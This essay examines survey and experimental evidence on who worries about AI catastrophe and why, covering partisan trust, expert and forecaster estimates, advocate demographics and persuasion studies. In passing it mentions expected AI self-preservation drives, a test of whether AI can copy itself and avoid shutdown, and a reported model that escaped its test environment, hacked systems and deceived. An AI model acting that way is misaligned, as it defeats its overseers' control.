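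Trends over time also cast doubt on the idea that people become more comfortable with AI as they become more familiar with it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, with the largest increase among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. In any one year, heavy users view AI more favorably than non-users do, but the country's opinion of AI worsened as its use of AI grew. If using AI made the heaviest users optimistic about it, something else must have outweighed that effect.

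The most likely explanation is news that reached users and non-users alike, which would fit the information account. But heavy users are not necessarily won over to AI. In the Rutgers figures, 48% of daily users said they were worried about it, nearly the same as the 50% of all adults.

### Does distrust predict concern?

Most people can't check for themselves whether an AI system will stay under control, so they have to rely on the companies that build it and the officials who regulate it. Their trust in these institutions could therefore affect their views on AI risk more than their knowledge of the technology does.

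A Quinnipiac University poll found in September 2026 that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival. These totals don't show how many people gave both answers. If the answers were unrelated, 54% of adults would give both (0.74 × 0.73), but the true figure could be anywhere from 47% to 73%. Distrust and concern could therefore be negatively related, unrelated or almost perfectly correlated.

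Distrust of AI executives, like conspiracy belief, could either raise or lower concern about AI risk. People who distrust these executives may expect them to cut corners, but may also doubt their warnings.

The available studies of individuals measure outcomes other than perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in either technology firms or government. One might expect people who distrust an industry to want rules for it, but the regression also held perceived risk fixed, which would hide any effect distrust has by making AI seem riskier. A regression with perceived risk as the outcome would be a better test.

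Trust in AI itself is a much stronger predictor, but of general attitude toward AI rather than views on its risks. NORC found that most people with at least some trust in the information AI provides expected AI to make society better, compared with 5% of people with no trust in it. The two questions measure nearly the same thing, so this result is little evidence of what causes either opinion.

### Identity or judgment

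Distrust could be a form of group loyalty or a reasonable conclusion from what companies and governments have done. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) offers a partial test, because Pew asked the same questions before and after the change of president.

| Not too much or no confidence in | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2026 |
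|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The reversal on government looks partisan, but Democrats who want strict rules also had a substantive reason to change their view when a president who opposes such rules took office. This explains less well why the parties also moved apart on the companies, since the election did not change who runs them. Rutgers found a similar swap in confidence that AI will act in the public interest, which fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026 and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both parties' judgments of AI may therefore depend partly on who is in power.

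Party nevertheless explains very little of the distrust. Even with a Republican president in office, 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. If there are equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, the 13-point gap between them explains only about 2% of the variance in answers.

People also trust some institutions more than others, which suggests their distrust isn't blanket cynicism. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults for the Washington AI Network, found that 54% trusted independent scientists at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, compared with 36% for Congress. On regulation, adults overall trusted their member of Congress over an AI company's chief executive, by 34% to 26%, but the 18% who used AI several times a day trusted the chief executive more, by 44% to 34%. Heavy users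 may have learned from good products that the companies are competent, or they may side with an industry they depend on. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations. The network's gala sponsors include several AI companies.

If distrust of government drove concern about extinction, the two should have changed together in both parties. They roughly did among Democrats, whose lack of confidence in the government rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, while liberals' concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 between 2023 and 2026. Republicans' lack of confidence fell by 9 points, but conservatives' concern fell by only 1. The comparison is loose because the years and groups don't match exactly, but it suggests that many conservatives came to trust the government more on AI without becoming less worried about extinction.

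## Experts and committed advocates

Men and women in the general public are about equally likely to pick AI from a list of possible causes of human extinction. But 84% of respondents were men in a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people want (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

The two results are compatible because becoming an alignment researcher takes more than worry. It also takes technical training, a grant or an employer, and usually a friend or a website to introduce the argument, and each of these favors some kinds of people over others. Suppose 100,000 people in a country have trained in machine learning, 85,000 of them men, and 1% of the men and 1% of the women go into alignment research. The field would have 850 men and 150 women. It would look like a male subculture to an outsider,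 even though trained men and women were equally likely to join.

Polls of the public therefore can't show whether Crawford and Andreessen were right about the people who argue that AI is dangerous, or explain why the best-known skeptics dismiss the risk. Yudkowsky is not a random member of the worried majority of Americans, nor are Andreessen and LeCun random members of the unworried quarter. Surveys of experts and activists come closer to answering these questions, but most are small, and their respondents tend to have a special interest in the subject.

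### Researchers who publish on AI

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The Harvard audience surveyed in that paper gave a median about ten times as high on nearly the same question.

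The appendix to the AI Impacts paper gives medians for several groups. Respondents estimated the probability of extinction. They also divided their probabilities among five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that can outperform people at every task. The table shows two of these five outcomes.

| Researchers | Extinction | Extremely good | On balance bad |
|---|---|---|---|
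| In academia | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| In industry | 5% | 12.75% | 15% |
| Studied in North America | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Studied in Asia | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Have thought little about the question | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Have thought a lot about it | 9% | 15% | 15% |

Researchers in industry and academia give the same odds of extinction from AI, though those in industry are slightly more hopeful about very good outcomes. This counts somewhat against Yampolskiy's suggestion that a financial stake in AI makes people dismiss the danger. It is only a modest test, because academics also gain when AI flourishes, and a survey of people who write papers reaches few of the executives whose stock options he had in mind.

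Researchers who studied in Asia gave a median 10% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. This counts against the idea that the fear comes from a Californian subculture. The researchers who studied in Asia also gave more weight to an extremely good outcome and less to a moderately bad one, so their higher estimate doesn't mean that they dislike AI. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a small shift in a group's answers can move its median from 5% to 10%.

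Researchers who had thought more about the question also gave higher median probabilities for both extinction and an extremely good outcome. Reflection may persuade people that AI will be very powerful, for good or ill, or people who already believe that may find the question more worth thinking about.

Experts seem less worried about AI than the public. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*) asked 118 authors of machine-learning papers and 396 American voters how likely 18 harms from AI were within a decade or two. The voters rated civilizational collapse, AI-run dystopia and extinction more likely than the experts did. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*) found that 119 academic AI experts also saw less risk and more benefit than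 1,110 members of the public. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 59% of the public and 46% of AI researchers agreed that AI systems with experiences of their own would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without them.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say which group is wrong. The experts might play down risks they help create, or the voters might be reacting to vivid stories about terrorists, and the data are consistent with both explanations. Only about 15% of the experts wanted AI companies to manage the risks, compared with about 26% of voters, which is slight evidence against the idea that the experts were protecting their industry. But only 118 of the 8,000 authors the researchers emailed responded (1.5%), so it is unclear how typical these experts are.

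### Tools and agents

Field tried to find out what drives the disagreement among experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements, which he had drawn from 42 interviews with AI researchers about their objections to AI safety.

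According to the paper's abstract, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's table gives 77%). Yet 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated." If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated. The 78% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many experts are concerned.

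Field describes two outlooks. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry. He found these outlooks by linking every pair of answers that correlated at 0.25 or more. This method shows which statements tend to go together, but it doesn't sort the experts into two types. A correlation of 0.25 means two answers share only about 6% of their variance, so many experts must mix the two outlooks.

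The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
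| Technical researchers should be concerned | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated, but by less than 0.4 on whether advanced AI will want to preserve itself, a belief supposed to be central to the "agent" outlook. Academics seem to accept much of the theory but doubt that it leads to disaster, perhaps because they expect people to remain able to switch AI off.

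Field's nine averages for safety researchers appear to come from only seven people, since all are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been through the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. The industry figures appear to come from 14 people, so the difference between industry and academia on whether the risks are overstated could easily be due to chance.

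### Ignorance or interest?

Field found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Of the experts surveyed, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Those more familiar with it agreed less that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

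The correlation behind this is −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variance in answers. The seven safety researchers could have produced nearly all of that correlation. Field's breakdown of respondents by job is consistent with a total of 86 people. If all seven researchers knew the term well, the other 79 people knew it as little as Field's percentages imply, and familiarity among those 79 was unrelated to thinking the risks overstated, the correlation across all 86 would still be about −0.22.

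His other figures have the same weakness. Among people who knew at least a fair amount about "scalable oversight," meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But only about 20 people (23% of 86) knew that much, so the 15% is three people. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 on that statement, which is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were among the 20, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%, and with so few people the difference from 41% could be chance.

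Differences in who replied could also produce a link between knowledge and concern. Hypothetically, if 20% of the researchers Field emailed knew the safety literature, half of them might be concerned, as might half of the rest. If 30% of those who were both knowledgeable and concerned replied, and 7% of everyone else, the overall response rate would be about 9%, close to the real one. Among those who replied, 81% of the knowledgeable would be concerned, against 50% of the others, although knowledge and concern were unrelated among all the researchers emailed.

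Field's explanation is still plausible, since people can hardly be moved by an argument they have never encountered. But few people read about instrumental convergence by accident, and those already worried about AI have the most reason to. To find out whether learning the material raises concern or concern leads people to learn it, researchers would have to measure concern beforehand, for example by surveying graduate students before and after a course on AI safety.

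Field ran a small test of this kind. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy, one by Leopold Aschenbrenner describing a dramatic near future, or a Wired article that didn't mention existential risk. Answers moved slightly toward concern, but not by more than chance could explain, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing the literature. Field also thinks people may be defensive about their views.

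Field treats the two camps differently in one respect. The concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about machine learning, including harder concepts such as Markov random fields. If unfamiliarity with safety concepts explains dismissal, then by the same reasoning unfamiliarity with machine learning might explain concern, as many dismissive people say. Field instead attributes this gap to the concerned experts' focus on future systems. The same kind of explanation would also work for the dismissive experts, who may not have read about instrumental convergence because they work on present systems.

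### Forecasters who have heard the arguments

A stronger test of the ignorance explanation is whether dismissive people remain dismissive after studying the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, came close to running this test in a 2022 tournament. Specialists and "superforecasters," generalists with an outstanding record of past predictions, estimated threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. Despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, neither group changed the other's views much.

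The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants for eight weeks in 2023, according to its report *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Both groups could summarize the other's case well. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that any change in their forecasts had causes other than the discussion.

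The skeptics forecast 0.12% after 80 hours of work, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain their low estimate. Many of them nevertheless regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high.

The concerned group's estimate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the median skeptic's 0.12% is about 1 to 830, so the odds differ by a factor of about 200. Seeing an event that is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't should double a person's estimated odds of catastrophe. The median skeptic would need to see nearly eight independent events of that strength, with none pointing the other way, to reach the concerned group's estimate.

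The participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap, so different expectations about the next few years didn't explain most of the disagreement. Doubt that powerful AI is possible didn't explain it either. The skeptics put the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned put it at 88%.

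The two groups differed much less over longer periods. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years by causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement is about how fast the world can change. The skeptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

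The institute's researchers trace this to differences in outlook that go beyond AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The concerned also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics distrusted as a way of forecasting.

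Readers of the institute's post disputed whether that last difference is one of temperament. One argued that it follows from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why the future will differ, while anyone who predicts continuity can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. He added that people in AI safety have a motive to believe their own arguments, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters lose little by changing their minds. But superforecasters also have something at stake, since their reputation comes from a method that relies heavily on how often things have happened before, and that method might fail for a risk with no precedent.

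The concerned and the skeptics both thought it would be highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. For both, this may reflect group loyalty, but it is also a sensible way to use other people's judgment, because if several careful colleagues become worried, they probably have a good reason.

The institute's recruitment limits what the comparison can show. It chose participants for their views, and it found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and through staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The concerned and the skeptics therefore differed in profession and social circle as well as belief. The 2022 tournament had a similar problem, because 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

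The institute's researchers also suspect a difference in personality. The skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines and answer emails, which suggests conscientiousness. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned were more open to new experiences. But the participants took no personality test. The skeptics were also mostly superforecasters, who earn that title by forecasting patiently for months, so they would look diligent whatever their views on AI.

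### Does accuracy favor either side?

In principle, forecasters' track records could be used to compare the two camps' judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%.

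This counts against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI progresses, which was part of their reason for not being very worried. It doesn't directly count against their extinction estimates, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk across participants.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did between mid-2025 and spring 2026. By spring 2026, superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, three years before the experts'. They were also the most hopeful group, with 69.8% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the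 United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

Their optimism doesn't extend to accidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts said 62% and the public 35%. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may still expect a lot of harm, and may expect more of it than a member of the public who fears extinction.

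In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If all experts accepted those two figures and disagreed only about the speed of progress, their forecasts should fall between 2% and 10%. The gap between 0.12% and 20% in the 2023 project is far too wide for that, even allowing for its different definition of catastrophe, so most of it must come from what people expect powerful AI to do.

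### Who the committed advocates are

More is known about alignment researchers and effective altruists than about other advocates. In early 2024 the technology company AE Studio, where Berg and his co-authors work, surveyed about 250 effective altruists as well as the 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on the websites LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that men outnumbered women by about 2 to 1 among the effective altruists and 9 to 1 among the alignment researchers.

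Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison. Four surveys that recruited experts in different ways give the following figures.

| Survey | Whom it recruited | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2023 | 118 authors of machine-learning papers | 84% | 11% |
| AE Studio, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | 84% | About 9% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | 272 experts on AI risks of all kinds | 68% | 26% |
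| *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) | 51 experts on advanced AI's safety and governance | 63% | 27% |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't select for concern about AI, and their sample is as male as the sample of alignment researchers. People who study AI's risks and governance are less male than either group. So the alignment community seems to be mostly male because machine learning is. A critic who says that worry about AI appeals to a certain kind of man has to explain why such men are equally common among people who publish on machine learning, who mostly put the risk at around 5%.

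The advocates also differ from the public in their politics. About 80% of the effective altruists and 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, while only two effective altruists and four alignment researchers called themselves conservative. YouGov's 2023 polling found that conservatives in the general population were no less worried about extinction from AI than liberals were. Roughly a third of American adults are conservative, so if concern alone determined who became an alignment researcher, the sample should have included about 40 conservatives. The most likely explanation for the shortfall is that the field recruits from universities and online communities with few conservatives, though part of it may come from respondents outside the United States.

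A community can shape its members' beliefs, but data from AE Studio suggest limits to that influence. AE Studio asked effective altruists how promising they found various causes and how promising they thought other members would find them. They predicted an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale for AI risk, but the actual average was 3.84, below global health and animal welfare. Similarly, most alignment researchers didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years but believed that their colleagues did.

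If members had simply adopted the view they attributed to their group, their own answers would have been closer to their predictions. The gap between the two doesn't prove that they think independently, since their predictions may still partly influence their views or affect what they are willing to say in public. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the group is a cult, because a cult's members would presumably know its doctrine and profess it.

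### Temperament

Both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to these causes. This would give some support to the charge that people worried about AI are simply anxious, though surveys of the public offer little evidence for it.

By contrast, the results of an earlier survey of effective altruists tended toward lower neuroticism than in the general population, according to one of its researchers in the comments to *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community*. He adds that without data over several years he can't tell whether the movement attracts emotionally stable people or loses anxious ones. The surveys used different samples, and AE Studio's included only readers of two websites who chose to respond. Age could also matter.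 Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and young adults tend to score higher on neuroticism than older people, so comparing the researchers with a norm for all adults would make them look unusually anxious even if they were typical for their age.

The leaders of alignment organizations, about 18% of the alignment sample, included a cluster of people with extremely optimistic general temperaments. This doesn't fit the doomsayer stereotype, although founding any organization probably takes optimism.

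AE Studio also used personality and moral values to predict respondents' opinions within the alignment community, and did significantly better than chance. More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The trait that best predicted whether they did was their score on a liberty scale, which measures resistance to government control. This comparison has an advantage over those with the general population because the people compared share a profession and use the same websites. However, it concerns what to do about AI, and nearly all the respondents had already accepted that the risk was worth devoting their careers to.

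### The missing opponents

None of these surveys recruited organized opponents of concern about AI risk, such as self-described effective accelerationists, staff of industry campaign groups, or academics who campaign against what they call AI hype. The eleven skeptics in the forecasting project come closest, but they were forecasters whom the institute paired with concerned participants, and they didn't have to be active in the public dispute. Field's respondents who thought the risks were overstated might also count, but he didn't collect personal data such as gender or politics.

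Without a comparison group of organized opponents, a description of the advocates does little to explain why they hold their view. For example, 55% of alignment researchers are progressive. If 55% of organized opponents were too, knowing whether someone was progressive wouldn't help predict which side they were on. If only 25% were, the odds that an alignment researcher is progressive would be nearly four times the odds for an opponent. Doctors face the same problem when they notice that most patients with a disease drink coffee, so they check how many similar people without the disease drink it.

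Comparing advocates with the general population shows only how people who spend their time thinking about AI differ from people who don't. Openness and conscientiousness probably distinguish anyone who writes papers or essays about technology. If so, AE Studio would have found a similar profile among accelerationists.

The missing data also make the debate uneven. Surveys have measured the neuroticism, politics and sex ratio of people concerned about AI risk, partly because these people like surveys and publish the results about themselves. A critic who wants to explain their beliefs by their psychology can therefore quote figures, but nobody has such figures for Andreessen's readers. The natural way to fill the gap would be to recruit accelerationists through their own forums with the same questionnaire and $40 donation, so that any bias from volunteering would affect both groups.

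Some of this comparison can already be made with public data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 118 machine-learning authors about the likelihood of extinction, their gender and the continent where they went to high school, and put the anonymized answers online. A few hours of analysis would show whether the women, or those who went to high school in Asia, were more worried. But with only 13 women in the sample, the gap between the sexes would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance.

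## What experiments add and what a correlation can show

Surveys show that Democrats now worry about AI more than Republicans do, but they can't show that party loyalty causes the difference. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of participants where a party leader stands on AI catastrophe, telling the other half nothing, and then asking everyone how likely a catastrophe is. Because the halves are chosen at random, they should be alike in age, temperament and knowledge, so a large difference in their answers would have to come from hearing the leader's position.

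Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or one that randomly varies who delivers a warning about extinction, for example a male engineer or a female pastor, to test whether people listen more to someone like themselves. The argument that either camp takes its view from its leaders therefore relies on the timing of polls and on experiments about other subjects.

### Party signals on other subjects

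In one of these experiments, reported in *Partisan self-interest is an important driver for people’s support*, researchers truthfully told randomly chosen participants that the Republican Party had gained more than the Democratic Party from targeted online ads in the 2016 presidential election. Republicans who learned this were less supportive of regulating such ads than Republicans who didn't, so their party's interest must have caused some of their opposition. Voters may reasonably consider party advantage when judging rules about advertising, because those rules affect who wins elections, but party advantage has no bearing on whether AI will escape human control.

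*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment with 4,451 participants. The researchers told some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, told others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, and gave a control group no information. They then asked questions that included one about support for an AI moratorium. This design can show whether people excuse their own side's misuse of AI, but it links a party to misconduct rather than to an opinion about how dangerous AI is.

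Party can also affect whether people listen to a messenger. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, over three rounds, about an economic misconception they held. A short message telling participants that the chatbot was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. Warnings about AI from a politically suspect source might be less persuasive by a similar amount, but this study was about economics and the messenger was a chatbot.

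Political framing can also change opinions of a new technology. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a 2015 experiment by Bolsen and Druckman on fracking and carbon nanotubes. Support for these technologies could rise when people received scientific information and fall when they received politicized information. It recovered when the researchers warned people about the politicized information, corrected it or prompted them to be accurate.

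Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, report two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while thinking harder did not. If this carries over to AI, party leaders could have a lot of influence on people's views about it, because many Americans say they understand little about AI.

A trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, scheduled for August to November 2026, randomly assigns participants to reflect on one of their identities, such as their economic identity. Participants report what they expect from AI before the reflection and divide $100 among four organizations after it. The trial also records their views on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, but not on catastrophe.

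### What news and arguments do

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on the content of warnings, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in style or political slant.

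The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the headlines explain about 1% of the variance, roughly as much as being an egalitarian explained in Livingston's study of aversion to AI. A few minutes of news can therefore affect opinion about as much as some lasting traits do, at least during the survey.

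The effect is less certain than the sample size suggests. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that their capability question mixed how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. On a ten-point version of the question, the increase was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of tests. The article reports only average effects across all participants, so it doesn't show whether liberals and conservatives responded differently.

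The Harvard lecture in March 2026 exposed people to much more argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction, then discussed objections with a moderator for about 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate rose by one band, but 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

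People who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of 15 people who had heard a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. This fits the idea that arguments change people's minds the first time they hear them. If the arguments had persuaded the experts when they first heard them, the experts should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, but familiarity had no significant correlation with estimates before the talk. Self-selection could have hidden a difference, since newcomers who choose to attend a talk about extinction are probably already worried.

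The lecture poll had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the setting. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may feel expected to give a higher number. About half of the roughly 180 attendees didn't complete both surveys, and Soares co-wrote both the paper and the book he was presenting.

Persuading people that extinction is likely is different from getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged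 18 to 24, so the results were less uniform than the abstract's claim that the pattern held "across all demographics."

A forced choice between messages, like YouGov's list of threats, measures only relative appeal, so a low score doesn't mean people dismissed the risk. But the extinction message scored low in nearly every group, which is evidence against the idea that one large demographic group is especially receptive to talk of extinction.

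The messenger mattered in focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible after that.

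An actual incident may be better evidence than an executive's opinion. But Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. The second script differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction, and news about AI could have changed between the rounds.

### Drawing apart on the same evidence

The conservatives in the first round may have rejected the executives' warnings because worrying about AI didn't suit their group, or because they had an ordinary reason to distrust the executives. The same ambiguity arises whenever two groups respond differently to the same evidence, or move further apart after seeing it.

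Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how this can happen without any bias. To get their new odds that a claim is true, a person multiplies their old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, gives an invented example in which people read a study of climate change and agree that its findings are three times as likely if humans are the main cause of warming. Daphne, a Democrat, starts with odds of 0.5 to 1 (33%) that humans are the main cause and ends at 1.5 to 1 (60%). Rita, a Republican, starts at 0.01 to 1 (1%) and ends at 0.03 to 1 (3%). The gap between them grows from 32 percentage points to 57, though both gave the study the same weight. If a pollster had asked only whether they believed humans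 were the main cause, Daphne would have changed her answer and Rita would seem to have ignored the evidence.

People who start with the same view can come to disagree if they trust different sources. Suppose two people put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, and both hear the head of an AI company warn about it. The first thinks executives are twice as likely to give such a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. The second thinks they are half as likely, because such warnings are mostly advertising and an executive with a truly dangerous product would keep quiet to avoid regulation.

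| Listener | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the executive | 1 to 9 | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Suspects a sales pitch | 1 to 9 | ½ | 1 to 18 | 5% |

In a 2019 review, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change fits two explanations equally well. People may be defending their side's position, or they may want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible.

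The groups people belong to can shape whom they trust. Someone who grew up among Republicans may trust Republican politicians for the same reason most people trust their family doctor. Their party would then affect their view of AI even if they weighed each piece of evidence honestly. This is a weaker claim than the usual identity explanation.

### Can an experiment isolate the motive?

Kahan agrees that a widening gap proves nothing by itself. He argues that researchers should show everyone the same evidence and randomly vary only whether accepting it would suit their group. In one such experiment, he and his colleagues showed people a highly credentialed scientist and told half of them that the scientist thought a risk such as global warming was high, and the other half that he thought it was low. People tended to accept the scientist as an expert when he took the position most common among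 those who shared their outlook.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object that designs like this often change more than the motive. A randomized treatment isolates a cause only if it affects the answers through that cause alone, a condition called excludability. Telling people that a scientist denies global warming also gives them information about the scientist. Someone who already has good evidence of warming has reason to doubt the scientist's expertise, just as a patient would doubt a doctor who called smoking harmless. Kahan uses the term confirmation bias for judging evidence by how well it fits existing beliefs, and he distinguishes this from protecting an identity. He thinks confirmation bias leads people away from the truth, but he accepts that Bayes' rule doesn't forbid it.

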